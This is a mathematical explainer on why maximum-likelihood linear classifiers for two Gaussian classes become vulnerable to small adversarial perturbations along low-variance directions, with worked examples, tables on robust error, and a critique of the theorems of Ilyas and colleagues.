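# Gaussian models in which maximum-likelihood classifiers rely on non-robust directions

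## Two Gaussian classes and an adversary

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "dog" or "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier returns the wrong label. One explanation of why such slight alterations work starts from a problem simple enough to solve exactly, in which two classes of data form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with the same shape but different centres. The most accurate classifier for this problem can rely heavily on a direction in which the two centres lie close together, provided the data vary even less in that direction. Such a direction is called non-robust because, although it helps to predict the label, an adversary limited to small changes can erase the difference between the classes along it.

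### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The alterations can be very small. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) changed each pixel of a dog photograph by at most 1.6% of its brightness range, and a current model that answers questions about images described a cat.

The effect also occurs in simple models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and chooses the label from the sign of the sum. Theirs misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered that much.

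The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the adversary may make. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat it as a set of allowed changes around each input. For images, they choose the set so that an altered picture still looks the same to a person. A classifier's clean error is the share of unaltered inputs it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong when the adversary makes the worst change within the budget to each one.

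Adversarial training aims at the second number directly. For each training example, an inner step searches within the budget for the change δ that most increases the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. An outer step then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered example. As Mądry and colleagues write it, the goal is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

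where L is the loss and E the average over the data. The two steps alternate, because a change that fooled the classifier before an update may not fool it afterwards. For a neural network nobody can solve the inner step exactly, so the usual method follows the slope of the loss uphill in small steps and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search 100,000 times around each of several images and found final losses packed closely together, which suggests (without proving it) that the search comes near the worst case. For a linear classifier the inner step has an exact answer, and most of the theory depends on that.

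*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) still counts adversarial training among the most reliable defences. Stronger attacks have broken many defences that require less computation. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An account of adversarial examples should explain the lower accuracy on unaltered images as well as the vulnerability to attack, and both occur in the Gaussian model.

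### The data model

A label y takes the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x, a list of d numbers called features, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ:

x ~ N(yμ, Σ).

One cloud is centred at μ and the other at −μ, and the line between them is the mean direction. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) trace the model's use in this field to a 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues, who assumed round clouds. The interesting behaviour requires clouds of a more general shape, which Σ describes.

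Σ is a d × d matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of the features and whose other entries record how pairs of features vary together. With Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the two features vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so each cloud is an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide. If the features are correlated, the ellipse tilts. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have variance 1, with covariance 0.9. They usually brighten and darken together, so the cloud is stretched along the direction (1, 1), where its variance is 1.9, and thin along (1, −1), where its variance is 0.1. The axes of the ellipse are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. A covariance is isotropic if the variance is the same in every direction, and anisotropic otherwise.

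An anisotropic cloud makes ordinary distance a poor guide to how unusual a point is. A step of length 1 from the centre is unremarkable along the long axis of diag(1, 0.01), and along the short axis it lands ten standard deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring a displacement v in units of the data's own spread:

√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

Here Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, divides by the variance along each axis. The first step has Mahalanobis length 1 and the second has length 10.

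### The most accurate rule

The two labels are equally common, so the best guess for any x is the class under which x is more likely. The logarithm of the Gaussian density is a constant minus half of

(x − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − yμ),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the centre of class y. The constant is the same for both classes because they share Σ. Comparing likelihoods thus comes down to asking which centre is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. Since y² = 1, the expression multiplies out to

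xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2y μᵀΣ⁻¹x + μᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The first and last terms do not depend on y, so they cancel when one subtracts one class's log-likelihood from the other's. What remains is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the rule is

sign(μᵀΣ⁻¹x), or sign(wᵀx) with w = Σ⁻¹μ.

This is the standard classifier, also called Fisher's linear discriminant. If the classes had different covariances, the quadratic term xᵀΣ⁻¹x would not cancel, and the boundary would generally curve. Unequal class sizes add a constant to the score but do not change w (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*).

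When Σ is diagonal, each weight is simply the feature's mean shift divided by its variance, μᵢ/σᵢ². A steady feature can earn a large weight on a small shift. Only for isotropic data does the rule reduce to sign(μᵀx), with the weights pointing along the mean direction. (That shorter form is the one Dan and colleagues print when they introduce Fisher's rule. A lemma later in their paper has the Σ⁻¹ that the general case needs.)

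The clean error of any linear rule follows from one fact about Gaussians, that a weighted sum of Gaussian features is itself Gaussian. Multiply the score by the label, so that a positive value means a correct answer. The result, y wᵀx, has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw. The rule errs when this number falls below zero, which happens with probability

Φ(−wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Putting w = Σ⁻¹μ makes both wᵀμ and wᵀΣw equal to μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and the clean error of the standard classifier becomes

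Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)).

The argument of Φ is minus the Mahalanobis length of μ, which is half the Mahalanobis distance between the two class centres. The classifier errs on about 16% of inputs when this length is 1, 2.3% when it is 2 and 0.13% when it is 3. No classifier has a lower error rate on unaltered data.

### Norms and dual norms

The adversary's budget also needs a measure of size, and the usual choices ignore Σ. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For the vector (3, −4), these norms are 5, 4 and 7. In two dimensions, an ℓ2 budget lets the adversary move a point anywhere within a circle, and an ℓ∞ budget anywhere within a square.

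Bunzel lists 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 as the standard budgets for CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Although 8/255 is the smaller number, the ℓ∞ budget allows changes with a greater ℓ2 length. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

An adversary's effect on a linear rule depends only on how far it can push the score wᵀx. The dual norm ‖w‖* measures the largest possible push, which is the maximum of wᵀδ over all changes δ of size at most 1. Under ℓ2, the best change points along w, so ℓ2 is its own dual. Under ℓ∞, the adversary moves every feature by the full amount in the direction of its weight's sign, so the score moves by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm. For w = (3, −4), the best ℓ2 change of size 1 is (0.6, −0.8), which moves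 the score by 5, and the best ℓ∞ change of size 1 is (1, −1), which moves it by 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the ℓ1 norm of the weights can grow with the number of features, so small changes to many features can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a rule has 1,000 weights of size 0.1. Changing every feature by 0.01, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by 1. With ten such weights, the same change would raise it by 0.01.

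### The error under attack

The robust error of a linear rule now takes only a few lines. For an input with label +1, the adversary lowers the score as far as the budget allows, from wᵀx to wᵀx − ε‖w‖*. For label −1 it raises the score by the same amount. Either way the label times the score drops by exactly ε‖w‖*, so the rule survives the attack only if

y wᵀx − ε‖w‖* > 0.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from this condition for any norm, and Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues work the ℓ∞ case through in full. The left-hand side is still Gaussian. Its variance is wᵀΣw, as before, and its mean has fallen to wᵀμ − ε‖w‖*. The robust error is therefore

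Φ( (ε‖w‖* − wᵀμ) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Setting ε = 0 recovers the clean error. The error depends only on the direction of w, because any positive scaling factor cancels. The worst perturbation is the same for every input in a class, so the attack shifts each class's whole distribution toward the boundary. If ε‖w‖* exceeds wᵀμ, this shift carries each class mean across the boundary and the error rises above 1/2.

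An example from Dan and colleagues shows that two problems with the same clean error can have very different robust errors. Both problems have 100 features, isotropic covariance Σ = I and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6. In the first, μ is 0.6 in every feature; in the second, it is 6 in the first feature and 0 in the rest. Both means have Mahalanobis length 6, so the standard classifier errs on about one clean input in a billion in either problem. In the first problem, the numerator of the formula is zero under attack and the robust error is 50%. In the second, the adversary removes only 0.6 of the 6, and the robust error is about three in a hundred million.

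If the adversary's budget is as large as μ, measured in the adversary's norm, the adversary can shift both classes to the origin, where they coincide and no classifier can tell them apart. Kumano therefore assumes a budget smaller than the norm of μ, which covers all the cases of interest.

### Two measures of distance

Rescaling the axes until the clouds are round shows what anisotropy adds. For Σ = diag(1, 0.01), this means stretching the second axis tenfold. Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary distance, and the adversary's circle of radius ε becomes an ellipse that reaches ε along the first axis and 10ε along the second. Relative to the spread of the data, the same budget allows the largest shift in the directions where the data vary least, which are the directions Σ⁻¹ weights most heavily. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues,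 2020) uses this change of coordinates to extend its results on ℓ2 attacks from isotropic to general covariance.

The conflict would disappear if the adversary's budget were a Mahalanobis distance. The dual norm of w would then be √(wᵀΣw), and the robust error would simplify to Φ(ε − wᵀμ/√(wᵀΣw)). The same w would minimise this and the clean error at every ε, as Bhagoji and colleagues point out. They add that when the adversary's norm differs from the Mahalanobis norm, the best classifier generally changes with the budget. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describing adversarial vulnerability in this model as a misalignment between the two norms.

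Accuracy on clean data depends on distance measured relative to the covariance Σ, while the adversary's budget limits distance in a norm that does not depend on Σ. When these two distances differ, what happens to the most accurate classifier, and what should replace it?

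## Fisher's discriminant on one steady and one fragile feature

A two-feature example with μ = (2, 0.3) and the same covariance as before, Σ = diag(1, 0.01), is enough to show what happens to the most accurate classifier. The second feature has a much smaller mean shift than the first, but it separates the classes better because its mean is three standard deviations from zero rather than two. A classifier that uses only the first feature errs on 2.3% of unaltered inputs, compared with 0.13% for one that uses only the second.

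The standard classifier uses both, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ = (2/1, 0.3/0.01) = (2, 30).

The second feature gets 15 times the weight of the first, although its mean shift is less than a sixth as large. The cosine of the angle between w and the mean direction μ is wᵀμ / (‖w‖‖μ‖) = 13 / (30.07 × 2.02) ≈ 0.214, so the angle is about 78 degrees. The squared Mahalanobis length of μ is 4 + 9 = 13, so this weighting gives a clean error of only Φ(−√13), about 0.016%.

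Now give an adversary an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about a quarter of the distance from a class mean to the midpoint between the classes. The worst change for an input with label +1 is a step of length 0.5 directly against w, which is roughly (−0.03, −0.50). Nearly all of it goes into the second feature. The centre of the class moves from (2, 0.3) to (1.97, −0.20). The first feature still adds 3.93 to the score, but the second now subtracts 5.97, and the total is negative. The robust error is

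Φ( (0.5 × 30.07 − 13) / √13 ) = Φ(0.56) ≈ 71%,

worse than tossing a coin. Under the same attack, the rule that looks only at the first feature errs 6.7% of the time. (The best possible classifier for this budget, derived in a later section, gets down to about 5.5%.)

### Why dividing by variance causes this

A feature's weight is μᵢ/σᵢ², so at the centre of class +1 the feature adds μᵢ²/σᵢ² to the score. An adversary who changes the feature by ε moves the score by ε|μᵢ|/σᵢ². Dividing by the variance scales both quantities by the same factor, so their ratio, ε/|μᵢ|, does not depend on the variance. To cancel a feature's average contribution, the adversary must therefore move it by |μᵢ|. This distance is 0.3 for the second feature, which is within the adversary's budget, but 2 for the first.

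The variance determines how much of the score comes from each feature. If both variances were 1, the second feature would supply 0.09 of a total of 4.09, or about 2%. An adversary would gain little by cancelling it, and the robust error would be 6.4%. With a variance of 0.01, the second feature supplies 9 of 13. With a variance of 0.0001, it would supply 900 of 904, the clean error would be practically zero, and the robust error would be practically 100%.

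We can also see this geometrically. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) shows that for two classes of equal size, the average distance from the data to a linear boundary, counting misclassified points as negative, is cos θ times half the distance between the class centres, where θ is the angle between w and the mean direction. Here that is 0.214 × 2.02, or 0.43, less than the budget of 0.5. A boundary at right angles to the mean direction would be 2.02 from the data on average.

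### Low variance is not enough

If the second feature had no mean shift, its weight would be 0/0.01 = 0, and the classifier would ignore it no matter how small its variance. The same holds for correlated features along each eigenvector of Σ. If μ has component aᵢ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ, then w has component aᵢ/λᵢ along it, so a small λᵢ increases the weight only when aᵢ is nonzero.

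The table varies the mean shift of the second feature and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Mean shift of second feature | Weights | Angle to mean direction | Clean error | Robust error (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0° | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | (2, 10) | 76° | 1.3% | 52% |
| 0.3 | (2, 30) | 78° | 0.016% | 71% |
| 0.5 | (2, 50) | 74° | below 0.001% | 23% |
| 1 | (2, 100) | 62° | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

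A shift of 0.1 lowers clean error by one percentage point but raises robust error by 45 points. A shift of 1 is twice the adversary's budget, so the adversary cannot cancel it, and the feature's low variance makes it reliable even under attack. The feature harms robustness only when it has low variance and a nonzero mean shift small enough for the adversary to cancel. The last row also shows that the discriminant can be at a wide angle to the mean direction without being vulnerable.

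### What estimation adds

All of these figures assume that μ and Σ are known exactly. In practice a statistician estimates them from training examples, which creates a second source of large weights on low-variance directions. *Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (Friedman, 1988) described this problem long before anyone studied adversarial examples. The largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix tend to be too large and the smallest too small. The score divides by these eigenvalues, so the error exaggerates the importance of the directions in which the sample varies least.

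The smallest sample eigenvalue is biased downward because it is the lowest variance that the sample shows in any direction. The sample variance along the direction of lowest true variance is right on average, but some other direction will usually have a lower sample variance by chance. Suppose 100 independent features all have variance 1 and there are 200 training examples. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random-matrix theory, puts the sample eigenvalues between roughly 0.09 and 2.9. Since the true variance is 1 in every direction, dividing by the smallest sample eigenvalue inflates a weight nearly twelvefold.

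Friedman notes that the bias is worst when the true eigenvalues are nearly equal and milder when they differ widely, and that it grows as the sample shrinks. It would have little effect in the running example, where the two features have variances a hundredfold apart. With fewer examples than features, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero and Σ⁻¹ does not exist. A common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, drops the directions in which the sample does not vary. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that as the ratio of features to examples grows without bound, the worst-case clean error of the discriminant with the pseudo-inverse tends to 1/2, even if the classes stay a fixed Mahalanobis distance apart. This happens because the few directions that the sample covers contain almost none of the mean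 shift.

When an eigenvalue is underestimated, the inflated weight makes the classifier both easier to attack and less accurate, whereas the weight of 30 on the second feature in the running example improves accuracy on clean data.

The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, as ridge regression does. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2016) uses this form, which raises zero eigenvalues to the constant and so makes the matrix invertible. Friedman instead blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which lowers the large eigenvalues and raises the small ones. When the identity term fully replaces the sample covariance, his rule assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean in Euclidean distance, and w points along the mean direction.

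In the running example, a constant of 0.1 changes the weights to (1.82, 2.73), so the second feature has 1.5 times the weight of the first instead of 15. The example has no estimation error for the constant to correct, and the clean error rises from 0.016% to 0.77%. *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) finds that, in general, ridge-regularised discriminants do worse when the mean difference lies along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. It proposes stretching the data along those eigenvectors before fitting. This may recover accuracy, but it also weakens the shrinkage of the weights an adversary would exploit. An ℓ2-robust classifier needs a constant of the same kind, but for a reason unrelated to sample size.

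### Stopping gradient descent early

Most classifiers today are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, without computing Σ⁻¹. If the weights start at zero and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the label, the first step points along the average of yx, which is μ. The weights therefore point along μ at first and only later turn toward Σ⁻¹μ.

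How fast it turns depends on the variances. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent with ridge regression along each eigenvector of the input covariance. In a direction with variance s, gradient descent reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of its final fit after training time t (the number of steps times the step size). Ridge regression with constant λ keeps a fraction s/(s + λ), and the two methods behave alike when λ = 1/t. At t = 10, gradient descent reaches almost the full fit where the variance is 1 and 9.5% of it where the variance is 0.01, while the matching ridge solution keeps 91% and 9.1%. Ali and colleagues proved that the estimation error of the early-stopped solution is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution.

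Applying their formula to the running example, with unlimited data and labels of ±1 as the targets, gives the following path. (The variances that govern the speed here are those of both classes pooled together, so they include the gap between the means.)

| Training time t | Second weight ÷ first weight | Clean error | Robust error (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after the start | 0.15 | 2.0% | 6.2% |
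| 1 | 0.27 | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.69% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 12.7 | 0.016% | 63% |
| no stopping | 15 | 0.016% | 71% |

Between t = 10 and t = 100, the clean error falls by less than one percentage point while the robust error rises by more than 50 points, so someone measuring only the clean error would see steady progress.

Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved a general result of this kind for regression, also with unlimited data. Under ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent's final solution can be arbitrarily far from the most robust one. Stopping at the right earlier point always brings the error under attack within a factor of about 1.69 of the lowest possible, but this requires knowing when to stop. The guarantee fails for other norms. If the data are isotropic, gradient descent learns every direction at the same speed and the weights grow along a straight line,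 so stopping early cannot favour the directions that are safe under a differently shaped attack budget.

Early stopping also limits estimation error. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied classification with anisotropic Gaussian inputs, noisy labels and more features than examples. Gradient descent run to convergence fits every training label, including the noisy ones. For a broad class of these problems, any classifier that fits every label needs at least exponentially many examples to come near the best clean error, while gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many. For any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped weights always lie within 45 degrees of some ℓ2-regularised solution, though this bound is loose.

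In some problems, stopping early makes a classifier less robust. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot within each class and overlaps between them, since some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak hardly varies within either class and separates them cleanly. Gradient descent learns this low-variance feature slowly, and until then the decision boundary passes close to the data. In their experiments, longer training made networks more robust, as did second-order methods, which correct for differences in curvature and so do not lag in low-variance directions.

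The last row of the earlier table explains the disagreement. When the second feature has a mean shift of 1, a classifier stopped just after training begins has a robust error of 2.6%, while the fully trained one has a robust error of less than one in ten million. Learning low-variance directions slowly protects a classifier only if the adversary can cancel the mean shift along those directions.

### Boundary tilting

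If finite samples inflate the weights on low-variance directions, overfitting might fully explain adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed something close to this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They measure the strength of a classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which point along the mean direction. Then they tilt the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary. With variances of 1 and 0.000001, tilting from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of predictions but leaves the boundary very close to the data.

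Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy, and a training method can use it to fit a few awkward examples. Tanay and Griffin tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s with linear support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide gap on either side. The weights lay about 4 degrees from the mean direction with the strongest regularisation and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation than that, training error approached zero, error on new digits rose, and low-variance directions dominated the tilt. Regularisation limited the tilt only when it acted on raw pixels. When they first rescaled the data to equal variance in every direction, the weights became perpendicular to the mean direction and a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip the label, although the classifier still performed very well on ordinary digits.

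They hypothesised that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, and that suitable regularisation might remove them. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, later conjectured that adversarial training works by undoing the tilt.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the geometry but dispute the cause. They argue that adversarial perturbations contain features of the data distribution, because networks trained on perturbed images with deliberately wrong labels still classify ordinary images well. This would not happen if the perturbations reflected only noise in one training set. They allow that overfitting may produce some adversarial examples.

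The running example supports their view for the Gaussian model. Its 78-degree tilt comes from the true μ and Σ, so an infinite training set would reproduce it exactly. Tanay and Griffin allow for this case. They distinguish tilts that lower the error rate, which they say can be very strong on some problems, from tilts beyond the most accurate classifier, which bring no benefit. Their claim about overfitting concerns the second kind.

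Regularisation can show whether the tilt comes from overfitting. When it does, as with the least regularised digit classifiers, reducing the tilt improves both robustness and accuracy on new data. In the Gaussian model with known parameters, where overfitting cannot occur, every reduction of the tilt raises the clean error.

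## The maximum-likelihood model of Ilyas and colleagues

The two-feature example shows that the standard classifier fails under attack for one choice of μ and Σ. Ilyas and colleagues wanted a general result that would relate vulnerability to the shape of the data and predict how adversarial training changes it. They obtained one by replacing the error count with a loss that measures how well a pair of adjustable Gaussians fits the data, and they let the adversary worsen the fit. This loss makes the problem solvable, but it also causes the main weakness in their results.

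### Fitting the clouds by likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. For an input x with label y, the loss is the negative log-likelihood

ℓ = ½ (x − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − yμ) + ½ log det Σ + constant.

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the centre of its own class. Larger fitted variances shrink this term but raise the second. With unlimited data, the average sum of the two terms is smallest at the true μ and Σ, and comparing the fitted likelihoods of the two classes gives the standard classifier. Multiplying each input by its label gives both classes the same distribution, so the task reduces to fitting a single Gaussian.

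The loss ℓ is −log p(x|y), which involves only the right class. Most classifiers instead learn to predict labels by lowering −log p(y|x), which depends on how the likelihood of the right class compares with that of the wrong one.

In the robust version, an adversary first changes each input to make the fit as bad as possible:

min over μ, Σ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ; yμ, Σ) ].

### The adversary's move

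Take an input of class +1 and write v = x − μ for its deviation from the class mean. (Class −1 is the mirror image.) The adversary cannot affect the log det term, so it maximises (v + δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v + δ). This function is convex in δ, so the maximum lies at full length, ‖δ‖ = ε. There the gradient must be parallel to δ, because otherwise the adversary could slide along the sphere and do better:

Σ⁻¹(v + δ) = λδ.

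Multiplying by Σ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ = (λΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ).

The multiplier λ is set so that δ has length ε, and at the maximum it is larger than one over the smallest variance. Along an eigenvector with variance s, the adversary adds 1/(λs − 1) times the input's existing deviation from its class mean. This increases the deviation along every eigenvector, by the largest proportion where the variance is smallest.

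In the running example, the input (3, 0.4) is one standard deviation above the mean in both features. With a budget of 0.5, λ is about 120 and the worst change is roughly (0.008, 0.50). This change raises the input's squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean from 2 to 37.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* that an input exactly at the mean has no deviation to enlarge, so the worst change is a step of length ε along the direction of lowest variance. The same fragility appears in flow-based models, which are much larger. These are neural networks that turn images into Gaussian noise by an invertible function, so they can assign each image an exact likelihood. Under one such model, Glow, changing the pixels of a frog photograph by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps raised the photograph's negative log-likelihood from 1.6 to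 150.

### Excess loss and the misaligned metrics

For their first theorem, Ilyas and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price. The adversary may move an input as far as it likes but pays C times the squared distance. The worst change keeps its form, with the constant C in place of λ, provided that C exceeds one over the smallest variance. The deviation v becomes (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)v. Since the average squared Mahalanobis length of v is d, the number of features, the attack raises the average loss by

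tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d.

Each variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1 to this total. With C = 200, the running example's variance of 1 contributes 0.01 and its variance of 0.01 contributes 3, so the excess loss is about 3.01. If both variances were 0.505, which keeps their sum the same, the excess loss would be about 0.04. The contribution is a convex function of s, so for a fixed sum of variances the total is lowest when they are all equal, which is the second half of Theorem 1.

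This result is the basis for the view of Ilyas and colleagues that vulnerability comes from a misalignment between the Mahalanobis and ℓ2 metrics. (The "exponential misalignment" of Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, is a different idea, which concerns the number of dimensions in the set of images that a network assigns to a class.)

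The theorem contains a slip. In both the preprint and the conference version by Ilyas and colleagues, it penalizes the adversary by ‖δ‖ rather than by its square. The result would be false with that penalty, because the squared Mahalanobis distance grows quadratically with the length of the perturbation and the penalty grows only linearly, so the excess loss would be infinite for every Σ. The proof uses the squared penalty, for which the formula is correct. It also drops the factor ½ from the likelihood, so the true values are half as large when the penalty is scaled to match. Neither slip changes which covariance is least vulnerable.

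The length of the adversary's moves also depends on the variances, even when the penalty C is fixed. At C = 200, the root-mean-square length is about 0.1 when the variances are 1 and 0.01, but only 0.01 when they are equal. Part of the gap between 3.01 and 0.04 therefore arises because the adversary moves inputs ten times as far when the variances are unequal. If the moves have a root-mean-square length of 0.1 in both cases, the excess loss for equal variances rises to about 0.42, still far below 3.01.

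The ranking holds in general for a budget of this kind. Against an elongated cloud, the adversary can enlarge every deviation by the same factor, which uses as much of the budget and does as much damage as it would against a round cloud with the same total variance. This is the best strategy against the round cloud, but the adversary can do more damage to the elongated one by concentrating on the thin directions.

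### A loss that ignores the decision

The mean μ does not appear in Theorem 1, so the excess loss is 3.01 for every row of the earlier table, even though the standard classifier's robust error ranges from below 0.001% to 71% as the second feature's mean shift varies. When the shift is 0, the classifier gives the second feature no weight, so the large excess loss comes entirely from input changes that cannot affect its decisions.

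The opposite failure, a low excess loss with a high robust error, occurs when both variances are 0.505 and μ = (0.4, 0). The excess loss is 0.04, the lowest that the total variance allows, but a budget of 0.5 is larger than the mean shift of 0.4, so the robust error is 56%.

Both failures occur because the adversary pushes each input away from its own class mean without regard to where the other class lies. For example, the input at (3, 0.4) moves to about (3.01, 0.90), which raises its score under the standard classifier from 18 to 33 and makes its correct classification more secure. Deviations v and −v are equally common and lead to opposite moves, so the adversary pushes exactly half of all inputs in the direction that favours the correct label.

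Theorem 1 also fits poorly with the paper's earlier definition of a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation. For a single coordinate xᵢ with a positive mean shift, the average of yxᵢ is μᵢ, and an attack of size ε lowers it to μᵢ − ε. The coordinate is therefore non-robust when μᵢ is below ε, whatever its variance. Yet they say that metric misalignment, which depends only on Σ, corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features.

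As the running example showed, the harm requires a small mean shift and a low variance in the same direction. Theorem 1 depends only on the variance, so it shows how much harm the shape of the data makes possible if the mean shift lies in a low-variance direction.

### What the robust fit learns

Theorem 2 describes the parameters that a learner arrives at when it fits the Gaussian against the adversary. The fitted mean is the true mean μ, and the fitted covariance is

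Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4).

A short argument leads to this formula. Suppose the adversary applies one linear map M to every deviation, so that δ = Mv. The perturbed data are again Gaussian, with the same mean and with covariance (I + M)²Σ, because M and Σ share their eigenvectors. The best fit to these data is Σ_r = (I + M)²Σ. The adversary, for its part, attacks the fitted model, so M = (λΣ_r − I)⁻¹. Along an eigenvector with true variance s and fitted variance s_r, the two conditions combine into

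s_r = s (λs_r / (λs_r − 1))².

Taking square roots turns this into a quadratic equation for √s_r, and its positive solution is

√s_r = √s/2 + √(s/4 + 1/λ).

Squaring this gives the matrix formula. A variance of zero rises to 1/λ, a very large variance rises by nearly 2/λ, and all others rise by an amount in between. Variances far below 1/λ therefore grow many times over, while those far above it hardly change in proportion to their size. This is close to the effect of ridge regularisation.

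The argument gives a point where neither side gains by changing its choice, but it does not prove that this point solves the robust problem. Ilyas and colleagues prove this in their appendix in two steps. The negative log-likelihood is not convex in μ and Σ, so a point with zero gradient might not be a minimum. They therefore rewrite it in terms of Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ, which makes it convex for any fixed M. They then apply a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967, which shows that one can differentiate a worst-case loss by finding the worst M for the current parameters and holding it fixed while taking the derivative. If this gradient is zero, the parameters are optimal.

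Adversarial training also holds the worst perturbation fixed when it takes a gradient step, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that it ends at exactly μ and Σ_r on this problem.

The budget ε determines λ. M increases the standard deviation along each eigenvector from √s to √s_r, so the average squared length of the perturbations is the sum of (√s_r − √s)² over all eigenvectors. This sum must equal ε². For the running example, the table shows the solutions to this condition and the results of attacking each resulting classifier with a budget of 0.5.

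| Budget during fitting | Fitted variances | Second weight ÷ first | Clean error | Robust error (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.01 | 15 | 0.016% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 and 0.039 | 4.0 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 and 0.086 | 1.9 | 0.56% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 and 0.31 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.33 and 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.7% | 5.7% |

With a fitting budget of 0.5, the condition number of the covariance falls from 100 to about 4.8, and the robust error matches the lowest any classifier can reach, to the precision shown. The match is partly luck. With a budget of 0.2 for both fitting and attack, the robust fit errs on 1.8% of inputs, compared with 2.6% for the standard classifier and 1.3% for the best possible one.

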